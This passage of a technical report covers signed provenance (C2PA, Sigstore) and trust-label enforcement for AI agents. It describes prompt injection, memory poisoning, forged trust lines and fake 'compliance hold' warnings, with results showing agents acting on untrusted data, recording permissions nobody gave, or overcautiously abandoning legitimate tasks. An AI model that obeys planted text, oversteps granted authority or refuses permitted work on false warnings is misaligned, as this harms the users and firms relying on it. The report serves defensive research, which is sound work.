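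An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example if the signing key is stolen. Revocation does not change files that are already signed. It works only if the checking software learns of the revocation, either by asking the authority online or by reading a recent status report stored with the file.

Signers can also obtain a trusted time-stamp by sending a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance standards for media, compares this service to a notary. Software can later use the record to confirm that the signature dates from before the certificate expired.

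### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, applies these methods to images, video, audio and documents. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version of the standard. The full specification for version 2.2, C2PA's *Content Credentials* from May 2025, has software build a credential in these steps:

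1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when somebody created it, with what tool, and whether AI generated any of it.
2. It adds one special assertion, the hard binding, which contains a hash of the file or of specified parts of it.
3. It lists the assertions and their hashes in a claim.
4. It signs the claim and includes the signer's certificate chain, usually with a trusted time-stamp.
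5. It packs everything into a manifest and embeds this in the file or stores it elsewhere.

To validate the credential, software checks the signature on the claim, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and compares the file with the hard binding. It also checks the signer's certificate against its lists of trust anchors. C2PA calls a credential "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List. A developer who reads "valid" as approval would accept a credential from an unknown signer.

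Whether a signer counts as "trusted" depends on which list the software uses. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, but files signed while the certificates on that list were in force still count as valid under the older rules. Users can also add their own trust anchors or keep a private list of individual signers they trust. The private list may suit the purchasing agent best, since an employee could phone the supplier, confirm its certificate and add it. The specification allows entries only at a user's request, so an agent should not add one in response to instructions in an email.

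The signer of a claim need not have written every assertion in it. The claim lists "created" assertions separately from "gathered" ones, which the signing software only collected. The signature protects both kinds from later changes, so software that ignores the distinction could treat a stranger's caption as the signer's own statement.

Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification also allows the hard binding to exclude the sections of a file that hold ordinary metadata, which often include a photograph's caption and date. Somebody could then rewrite the caption without breaking the binding. The signer can copy such fields into a signed assertion, but this protects an agent only if the agent reads the signed copy.

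The remaining difficulty is with combined files. When a brochure includes a photograph, the editing software checks the photograph's credential and records the result in the brochure's credential. Recipients usually cannot repeat the check because the original photograph is not in the file, so they have to rely on the software's record. A signed summary of an email would have the same limitation, since the signature could show which agent wrote the summary but would not let a reader check the email.

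### Credentials in text

Text is harder to sign usefully than photographs because people and software constantly copy, reformat and cut it. C2PA added plain text documents in version 2.3, which it announced in February 2026. For version 2.4, the company Encypher describes three methods in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*:

- A web page can contain the manifest or a link to it in the part of the page that browsers do not display.
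- Source code and other structured text can hold it in a comment or a header block.
- Plain text can end with a string of invisible characters that encode the manifest.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. There are 256, one for each possible byte value. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background document for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that using variation selectors to encode data breaks Unicode's rules for them. They concede that the design is unlikely to disrupt search or the display of text.

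A bigger problem is that retrieval systems often remove the manifest. Software that extracts only the visible text of a web page discards it, and defences against hidden instructions may delete the invisible characters that encode it. Patil's RAGShield, for instance, strips hidden text before it hashes a document and blocks the document if more than 20% of it was hidden. A 1,000-character email with a 4,000-byte manifest in variation selectors would be 80% hidden text, so RAGShield would block it if its filter counted those characters. A retrieval system therefore has to verify the original file before cleaning it.

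Cutting a document into chunks also weakens signed provenance, because the hash covers the whole document and cannot be checked against a single 350-token chunk. The system has to verify the document on arrival and store the result with every chunk, as an out-of-band label. That result is no longer a signature, so an attacker with access to the database could change "untrusted" to "trusted" without breaking any cryptography. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a convenient format for such results, but describes it as "not independently verifiable".

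### Signed software, models and agent descriptions

Agents also load programs, models and tools, for which developers have built separate signing systems. A build attestation is a signed statement about how software was built, such as which source code and build service produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for these statements, with three increasingly strict levels for the build process. The lowest level requires only that a record of the build exist, while the highest requires a hardened build service to produce and sign that record.

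Sigstore lets developers and build services sign files without long-lived private keys. The signer proves its identity through an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, and signs the file. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the account owner can look for signatures they did not make.

Ordinary users can already see both kinds of record. PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages, publishes an attestation for version 2.1.0 of Encypher's text library. It links the file's SHA-256 hash to a GitHub repository, an exact version of the source code and the automated workflow that published the file. The corresponding Sigstore log entry is number 1,704,046,350. An agent that installs the library can check that it has the same file the workflow published, but the attestation contains no evidence that anyone reviewed the code.

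Model signing uses the same principle. The developer hashes each file of a trained model, including its weights, and signs the list of hashes. This can reveal that somebody replaced the weights after release, but not that somebody poisoned the training data beforehand.

Signing is less complete for messages between agents. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Signing the card is optional. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, points out that the sender's identity is in the web request that carries an ordinary A2A message, not in the message itself. Nothing cryptographic links the two. If the receiving software saves the message and drops the request, as it might when writing to memory, the stored text contains no proof of who sent it.

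Han also cites A2ABreak, a security analysis that found 11 flaws in the protocol's design. One flaw lets an agent obtain private data by advertising capabilities that nobody has verified. A signature on the card would show who advertised them, which could help after an attack, but the claims could still be false. Signed tool descriptions have the same weakness. The attacker in Mo and colleagues' study could have signed the malicious tool's description, and whoever copied the skills in MetaCascade could have signed the copies.

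### Four claims that a signature does not settle

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed a statement about the exact bytes of a file. An agent that acts on the file usually relies on at least one other claim that the signature doesn't prove.

| Further claim | What would support it | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|
| The signer is who the agent thinks it is | A certificate from an accepted authority, in a name already linked to the supplier | A home-made certificate in Leica's name |
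| The signed statement is true | A signing device or program that nobody can trick | Nikon's signed fake photographs |
| The content is true | Evidence from outside the file | The SolarWinds updates |
| The item is current | A signed expiry date or a fresh list of current versions | Outdated official guidance |

#### Who the signer is

Anyone can create a certificate that names any company and sign a file with it. The resulting credential is intact, so it can be "valid" in C2PA's sense even though it is not "trusted". Somebody has already made such a certificate in the name of the camera maker Leica, using details copied from a real Leica photograph.

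The Trust List prevents this trick, but it may not identify the party the agent needs to verify. The signer in a C2PA credential is normally the camera or program that handled the file. C2PA says that its core standard does not directly address the identity of people or organisations, though extensions can add it. Without such an extension, a trusted credential on a PDF with new bank details might show only that somebody made it with an approved PDF editor, which a thief can use as easily as the supplier.

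#### Whether the statement is true: Nikon's cameras

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera with a firmware update on 27 August 2025. A week later, the photographer Adam Horshack reported a way to bypass them in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera's multiple-exposure feature blends several pictures into one and lets the user choose an existing file on the memory card as the first. The camera then signed the blended picture as one it had taken. If the second exposure was almost black, the imported picture would be nearly unchanged.

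Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended its authenticity service, according to an email to users quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). By then Horshack had extended the method from real photographs to an AI-generated image, which the camera also signed. Digital Camera World reported that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature.

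The signed record correctly identified the camera but was wrong about where the picture came from. The attack did not require a stolen key or any weakness in the cryptography. The flaw arose from the way Nikon combined signing with an old camera feature, and C2PA (2025) notes that its specifications do not define how companies implement them in practice.

The revocation covered every photographer with a certificate, including those who had never tried the trick. Horshack showed that other verification sites still accepted the false images afterward, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

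Two rules in version 2.2 of the standard could allow this. One makes the online check of a certificate's status optional, partly because the query could show an observer which file somebody is checking. Software that skips the check records that it did so. The other rule accepts a signature if a trusted time-stamp shows that it was made before the certificate was revoked. This protects genuine photographs taken before a key was stolen. But a Nikon forgery with a time-stamp from before the revocation could also pass, unless the authority recorded an earlier revocation date.

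An agent that stores verification results can also miss a revocation. For example, if it checked an image in early September, saved only "trusted" in its memory and discarded the file, it could not tell later whether the revocation affected that image. It would need to have saved the signer's certificate number with the result.

#### Whether the content is true

C2PA says that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". A signer can sign false content by mistake or deliberately, and an intruder inside the signer's system can get a genuine signature on false content.

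In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a genuine update. The signature correctly showed that the files came from SolarWinds. A build attestation might have exposed a file built on another machine, but a compromised build service could also sign an attestation for its own malicious output.

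The Australian invoice fraud had the same structure. Many mail servers use a system called DKIM to sign outgoing messages on behalf of their domain, and such a signature on the false invoice would have been valid.

#### Whether the item is current

A signature does not become invalid when the facts change. C2PA designed credentials with trusted time-stamps so that software can keep validating them indefinitely. This is more useful for an archive of photographs than for bank details, which can change. If a supplier signed a notice of its bank details in 2023 and changed banks in 2025, the old notice will still pass every check.

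Signing would not have helped with the outdated official guidance that Ahmed and colleagues collected, because nobody had altered it. A time-stamp can show that a document existed by a certain day, but not whether a newer one has replaced it. An attacker can exploit this by resending a genuine but outdated document. To detect that the document is outdated, the agent needs an expiry date inside the signed statement or a recent signed list of the documents that still apply.

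### RAGShield: signatures at the door of a retrieval system

Patil's RAGShield applies these ideas to documents entering a government question-answering system. It has five layers:

1. At ingestion, software removes hidden text and rejects documents with missing or forged signatures.
2. Retrieval gives more weight to documents from trusted sources.
3. Software carries the lowest trust level forward when it combines passages, and compares each new document with established ones.
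4. The prompt tells the model how trusted each passage is, and the answer cites its sources.
5. Software passes, flags or blocks each answer and keeps a log.

Each document comes with an attestation that contains a hash *h* of its cleaned text, a source name *s*, a trust level, a key identifier and a time *t*. The signature is

σ = Sign(private key, *h* ‖ *s* ‖ *t*),

where ‖ means that the software joins the values together. The trust level is not among the signed values. Somebody who could edit the stored record could therefore raise it without invalidating the signature, unless the software worked it out again from the source name each time.

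Patil tested the system with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of attacker, first without a defence and then with parts of the system.

| Attacker | No defence | Signature layer only | Comparison layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
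| Author of documents with hidden text | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The signature layer stopped every outsider but had no effect on attacks by insiders. The result for outsiders was almost guaranteed, because the software rejected unsigned documents and the simulated attackers had no valid key. Patil also replaced real signatures with HMAC, in which the signer and the checker share one secret, so the test did not cover certificates, revocation or stolen keys. The Nikon and SolarWinds cases suggest that problems are likely in those areas.

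#### What stopped the insiders

The comparison layer alone did as well as the whole system, so signatures added no measurable protection in this test. This layer runs three checks on each new document. The first looks for a similarity to an authoritative document of between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that a document that is similar but not nearly identical may contradict the original. The second tests whether enough existing documents resemble the new one. The third flags documents far from the average for their topic.

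The first of these, like Gao and colleagues' conflict check, could block legitimate changes. Patil reports no false alarms but does not describe testing any legitimate new documents, so the result is weak evidence of how often the system would block them.

The checks also rely on the existing documents being sound. The attack success rate stayed at zero when 2% of those documents were poisoned beforehand, but rose to 5.7% when 5% were poisoned and to 12.9% when 10% or more were.

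Patil then tried a harder attack, in which an insider changed one number in each of 20 stored documents. It succeeded on 17.5% of questions, because the checks examine only new documents. Checking the edited documents probably wouldn't have helped, because their average similarity to the originals was 0.9964, far above the range that counts as a possible contradiction. This also casts doubt on Patil's suggestion that the layer reliably catches small numerical changes in new documents, such as $15,000 becoming $15,500. The test documents may have differed from the originals in other ways too.

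A better remedy is to store each document's hash when the system goes live and recheck it regularly, since any edit, however small, changes the hash. Patil would also require a new attestation for every change. But if the insider holds the signing key, a second person would have to approve the new signature.

Signatures do help after an insider attack, because they identify the key behind the false document. Patil includes this benefit in a formula for the effectiveness of the defence:

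*D* + (1 − *D*) × *F*,

where *D* is the share of attacks that content checks catch and *F* is the chance that investigators trace one that got through. If *D* is 60% and *F* is 90%, the formula gives 96%, although 40% of the attacks succeeded. For a firm that has already paid a thief, tracing the culprit is a poor substitute for stopping the payment.

#### A bound that fails when unsigned documents can enter

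Patil also offers a theorem about attackers who cannot forge signatures. If a share *p* of the documents in the store have valid attestations, the theorem says that

attack success rate ≤ (1 − *p*) × success rate without the defence.

With 99% of documents signed, an attack that normally succeeds 97% of the time would succeed less than 1% of the time if the system refuses all new unsigned documents and the old ones are clean. Under those conditions the rate is exactly zero, because the attacker cannot add anything.

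If the system still admits some unsigned documents, signatures can protect much less than the bound implies, because an attack's success does not depend on what share of the store is unsigned. In the PoisonedRAG test, signing all the clean texts would not have kept the five planted ones out of the top results unless the software also used the signatures to filter or rank texts.

### What to infer from a missing signature

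Most documents have no signature, and the infrastructure for signing them is still new. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but most other government documents have no comparable system. C2PA launched a programme in June 2025 to test whether products meet its standard. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and C2PA reported interest from more than 120 other companies.

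Files can also lose their credentials after publication. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file with the wrong software can strip them, so a file without a credential may have had one originally. An invisible watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the content can sometimes be used to find the original credential. Neither is as reliable as the hash, because some watermarks can be removed or faked and a fingerprint gives only a probable match.

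C2PA gives somewhat inconsistent advice on missing credentials. In its deployment guidance, it recommends caution with any file whose credential is missing or invalid. In its general explainer, it answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such files, and warns against a two-tier system in which unsigned media always count as less trustworthy. The two positions are reasonable for different sources, as a short calculation shows.

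Suppose a thief can never produce the supplier's signature. The absence of one then multiplies the odds that a notice is fraudulent by

1 / *P*(no signature | genuine notice).

The next table starts from a one-in-ten chance of fraud.

| Share of the supplier's genuine notices that arrive with a signature | Odds of fraud multiplied by | Chance of fraud if the signature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
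| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 100 | 92% |

The more of a supplier's email normally arrives signed, the more suspicious a missing signature is. If the supplier rarely signs, a missing signature is almost meaningless. If the supplier signs everything but the firm's own mail gateway strips half of the signatures, the middle row applies. The agent's software therefore needs a record of what to expect from each source, kept where the author of an email cannot change it. Email already has something similar in DMARC, which lets a domain's owner publish a request that receivers reject messages that fail authentication.

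If a system has no record of which files should be signed, an attacker can get around signature checks by leaving the signature out. Blocking files with invalid signatures doesn't prevent this if the system accepts unsigned files, because an attacker who alters a signed file can delete its signature.

A system can also give unsigned documents limited trust based on weaker evidence. Patil proposes capping trust at 0.5 for a document that came from a known web address over an encrypted connection, on a scale where a fully signed document can reach 1. The cap rises to 0.6 if the system stored the document's hash on arrival, and to 0.8 if several official sources support the document. Patil designed these levels but did not build them. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 is hard to justify as a measure of truth, since a stored hash protects a false account number from later changes just as well as a correct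 one.

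## Showing labels to the model and enforcing them outside it

Even a carefully assigned trust label gives no protection until something acts on it. A visible label is printed in the prompt beside the item, and the model decides what to do about it. The alternative is enforcement, in which the surrounding software applies a rule based on the label, whatever the model decides.

A label shown to the model fails when the model ignores it or is misled by a competing claim in the attacker's text. Enforcing the label in software outside the model avoids both problems, but the rule has to cover every route to the harmful action, and the software has to apply it correctly.

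### Copilot and the confidential emails

Enforcement can fail even when the label is correct, as happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's admission that Copilot Chat was processing them incorrectly.

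The most direct account is Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), written by someone who runs an affected Microsoft 365 system. It quotes the 3 February advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for letting Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Nobody had forged or removed a label, and the policy was in place, but the software failed to apply it in Sent Items and Drafts.

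The author understandably did not notice the problem at first, since a summary of a confidential email looks like any other summary. The author also describes a test in which the policy worked. When asked about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply still revealed that a confidential email on the subject existed.

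Some gaps were deliberate. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation warning that content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. The purchasing agent could have a similar gap if its rule covered bank transfers but not edits to the supplier records where it later looks up account numbers.

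### Information-flow control

Information-flow control is a systematic way to avoid such gaps. As *Flowsh* (2026) describes it, the software labels every input, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper that introduced a system called FIDES, uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label is public (L) or secret (H). Their order is

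T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H,

where *a* ⊑ *b* means that data labelled *a* may go wherever the software accepts data labelled *b*. A trusted account number can therefore go into a draft that accepts untrusted data, but an untrusted one cannot go into a payment that requires trusted data. Combined items inherit the more restrictive label of each kind, so a trusted public document merged with an untrusted secret one gives an untrusted secret result.

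*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the check on a tool call as

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*,

where ℓ is the label on the choice of tool, ℓᵢ is the label on argument *i*, and π and πᵢ are the limits that the policy sets. Suppose the payment tool requires a trusted account number. The number in the supplier's email has the label U, and U ⊑ T is false, so the software blocks the payment.

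A second policy protects secrets by letting the agent send data only to recipients who are allowed to read it. *Flowsh* also discusses a looser version in which a call must satisfy only one of the two policies. A user could then deliberately send a confidential price list to an outsider, but a planted instruction could not make the agent send it.

#### Two models in CaMeL and FIDES

Once the planning model has read an untrusted email, the email may influence everything the model does next. Under strict labelling, even the model's choice of tool then gets the label U, so the software has to block every consequential action. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

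*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL does it. Applied to a request to pay the roofing supplier's latest invoice, the method has four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the number, it calls a second model, which reads the invoice but has no tools.
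3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the invoice. The thief can still change the account number, since the program will use whatever number the invoice contains. Separating the models does not prevent this, so CaMeL needs the check in the fourth step.

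According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), FIDES stores the output of external tools in variables, whose content cannot steer later actions without further secure processing. These variables resemble the handles in PerMIT, which let a model pass on a value it has not seen.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of ordinary performance as comparatively modest. Those attacks were planted instructions, the kind of attack CaMeL's design handles best.

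### PIPES: a limit for each field

One label for a whole tool response can be too coarse. In the food-delivery case, the platform's ratings and the merchants' tags arrive in the same response. If the software treats that response as untrusted, the agent cannot use it to choose a restaurant. If it is treated as trusted, the agent may accept the false rating in the tags.

Kariyappa and colleagues therefore built PIPES to screen each part separately before the agent reads it. Every field has a contract that states who controls it and what kind of information it may convey. A merchant's tags may describe the food but not establish a platform rating. Fields with a fixed format, such as numerical ratings, go through a mechanical check and then serve as reference data. A language model examines the free-text fields and flags any that exceed their contract or contradict a more trusted field. In the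 experiments, the software removed whatever the model flagged.

Emails and web pages have no such narrow fields, so PIPES bases its expectations on the agent's recent actions. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from someone else with different content would fail the check.

Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker up to ten attempts per task and, after each failure, showed it the agent's reasoning and the verdicts from PIPES. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, PIPES reduced average attack success over six groups of tasks from 84.7% to 2.3%. Performance on ordinary tasks did not drop; it was 92.5% with PIPES and 90.6% without. GPT-5.6 Luna was harder to attack even without PIPES, which reduced attack success from 21.6% to 1.1%.

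The final removal is automatic, but a model selects what to remove, so PIPES is less predictable than a fixed policy in CaMeL. The same Gemma model served as both attacker and screener, and a stronger attacker might do better. PIPES does not check whether content is true, so a false account number sent from the supplier's hacked mailbox would probably pass.

### Six models, with and without enforcement

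Enforcement might be unnecessary if capable models already respect visible labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this by running six models through the same simulated office work. Each run had 60 sessions and 135 requests involving invented companies' payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients. The user stated 20 of these details directly, and another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents.

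Each run also had 30 planted items, or 150 per model over five runs. One third contained an instruction to take an extra action, such as copying material to an outside address. Another third contradicted a detail the user had given, and the rest supplied a detail the user had never given. A request that depended on each item followed 1 to 40 sessions later.

Motwani compared three versions of the memory software. The first kept no record of sources. The second showed the model each memory's source and trust label but enforced no rules based on them. The third enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not trigger an action. If a request needed an untrusted value, the software showed the value and its source to a simulated user, who approved planted values 10% of the time. The software then treated approved values as trusted statements by the user.

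| Model | Planted items saved | Attack success, no defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The large differences without a defence came mostly from what each model chose to save. After that, a planted item usually succeeded.

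With visible labels, models that saw both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The models differed when they had only untrusted memories and the user wanted an action, as when an agent pays a new supplier for the first time. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used the untrusted memory in 566 such cases, while Terra used it in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349.

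The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from confirmation requests that the simulated user wrongly approved. When the user approved half of the planted values, Llama's rate rose to 15%. The rates for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku stayed at zero because those models never proposed an untrusted value for approval. A cautious model therefore still helps under enforcement, because it leaves the user with fewer decisions to get wrong.

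#### What the labels cost

Motwani also ran the same work without planted items. The next table shows the share of requests each model completed correctly without involving the user, and what happened to the rest under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels | Correct after confirmation | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
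| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached 86% under enforcement because of how the test worked. The agent needed each of the 15 genuine outside details at some point in 105 requests. The first use of each cost one exchange with the user, and later uses cost nothing. The share completed without the user was therefore

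1 − 15/105 = 86%.

An agent that used the same 15 details in 1,050 requests would need the user for only about 1.4% of the requests, provided the details never changed. It would need the user much more often if it dealt with a new supplier almost every time.

Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the cautious models more, because of how the software merged memories. Every five sessions, it combined entries on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. If the user had confirmed an account number, merging it with the supplier's untrusted email made it untrusted again, and the model later repeated its question. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about a detail the user had already supplied. The enforced version never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones.

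This also complicates the comparison of attack success. The enforced version both changed the merging rule and restricted actions. With visible labels alone, merging could destroy the trusted entry that a model would otherwise have preferred, which may explain some of the successful attacks on Llama and Terra. Visible labels with separate merging might have done better, but Motwani did not test that combination.

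#### Fixed attacks and an ideal user

The planted texts were fixed templates, and about half were crude, with instructions to ignore an earlier setting. The five models other than Llama saved something from 12% of their readings of the crude documents (34 of 290) and 53% of their readings of the plainly worded ones (132 of 250). An attacker who used only plain wording would presumably have done better than the table shows, and one who adapted to the labels might have done better still. Wording matters less for the enforced rules, which do not depend on it.

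When a model asked for an account number, the simulated user always gave the right one at once, which is unrealistic. A real employee might look up the number in the same email that misled the agent and type in the thief's. The software would then store that number as a trusted statement.

### Why other tests of labels disagree

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found that visible labels work well. They built 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came from the user in one version and from an unauthorised source, such as a tool result, in the other. A later request could be completed only by using the claim, so the model should act in the first version and hold back in the second. The table gives averages for seven models.

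| What the model saw | Acted without authority | Completed authorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim, always with the lowest label | 5.1% | 5.1% |

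The last row is an extreme example of the danger of lowest-trust merging, because almost all the useful work stopped along with the attacks. The 5.1% average comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which completed 35.1% of authorised tasks because it often ignored the label. The other six models completed almost none. GPT-5.4 mini was also the outlier with correct labels, acting without authority in 33.1% of cases when the wording did not name the source.

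In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested a plain "unverified" tag on an agent that grants access to computer systems. The agent's memory falsely listed a user as having high clearance. Without the tag, all five models wrongly granted access in 77% of cases. With it, the rate fell to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not change for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but only because the models then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.

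The two kinds of label gave the models very different information. Zhan and colleagues used three labels, explained in the prompt what each one permitted, and attached them correctly. Kwon attached the same unexplained tag to true and false memories alike, so no model could have used it to tell them apart. Several of Kwon's models were also much older. When Kwon added a reliable staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly, because they could check the memory against the directory.

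Motwani's results fit both studies, since some models treated a visible label as binding and others hardly responded to it. A developer could test how an agent's model responds to labels, but the result may change with the next update.

Enforcement can interfere with legitimate work far more than it did in Motwani's test. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents whose memories recorded who had permission to buy, trade or change systems. Even without an attack, the agents' own summaries sometimes recorded permissions that no one had given. A filter kept a permission only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant it. The filter cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell from 93.1% to 53.2%.

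The filter deleted valid permissions whenever the record also cited a colleague who had only mentioned them. It still let some false permissions through, because a summary can cite the right manager and misstate what the manager allowed. In Motwani's test, a blocked value led to a question, and the answer restored the value. Cerruti and colleagues just removed the record. How much valid information is lost to enforcement therefore depends heavily on what happens after the software blocks something.

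### Forging the label in the text

The attacker could not change the labels in any of these memory tests, but two other studies let the attacker forge a label that the model reads.

Han sent malicious messages from one agent to another, each asking the receiving agent to install a tool that would let the sender steal a decoy file. Han measured how often the receiving model failed to refuse, whether or not the surrounding software later stopped the theft. A strong label, explained in the system prompt, marked the message as untrusted and as coming from another agent. The rate of failing to refuse fell from 84% without a label to 28% with the strong label in OpenClaw, and from 74% to 13% in Claude Code. A weak label, which marked the message only as coming from another agent, helped less.

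The attacker then added one line at the top of the message, claiming it came directly from the local user. The table gives the share of 100 runs, spread over five models, in which the model failed to refuse.

| Agent software | Weak label | Weak label, forged line | Strong label | Strong label, forged line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
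| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

The forged line removed the strong label's advantage in Claude Code but had no clear effect on it in OpenClaw. The cause is unknown, because Han had to add the labels to both programs and they differ in many other ways. The rise in Claude Code came mostly from two of the five models. Averaging over the three programs would hide these differences, and a developer cannot safely assume that a label tested in one program will work in another.

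Other text in the prompt can also outweigh a genuine label. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code, when Han gave the model a memory of successfully completing a similar task, failures under the strong label rose from 10% to 80%, even without the forged line. These were small tests of 20 runs each.

Over the 1,200 main runs, the models failed to refuse 591 times, and restrictions in the surrounding software blocked 234 of those attempts. The attacker obtained the file in 340 runs. These agents had no way to verify the sender, so the experiment does not show how well a forged line would work if messages were signed.

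### False warnings and the official record

An attacker may also want to keep the agent from acting. A rival of the roofing supplier could send an email claiming that the supplier's account is under investigation, and a cautious agent might stop paying genuine invoices.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with 51 tasks that the agent should complete. The attacker added an urgent "compliance hold" to text the agent would read, such as a document. When the prompt told models to put caution first, the share of tasks they completed without the attack but failed after the false warning rose from 9.8% to 86.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 21.6% to 64.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 27.5% to 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

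Xiao then gave the models source tags and told them to check any warning from an unverified source against official records or the content itself before stopping. Compared with the cautious prompt, this raised completion on 15 document tasks from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4.

Xiao tested this defence by first forging the tag to label the source authoritative and verified. In a separate condition, the attacker also changed the official record. The table shows how often each model declined to complete the task.

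| Condition | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True source tag | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Forged source tag | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| Altered official record | 100% | 93% | 93% |

Forging the tag changed little, probably because the models could still see that the official record listed the document as approved. Han's agents had no comparable record to consult. However, the forgery was weak. The false warning's text still described its source as unverified and low-trust, which contradicted the forged tag, and a competent attacker would leave those words out.

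The contrast was also smaller in 16 publishing tasks, where models declined 19% to 50% of the time with a forged tag and 62% to 69% with an altered record. With so few tasks, one or two different decisions would change these percentages noticeably.

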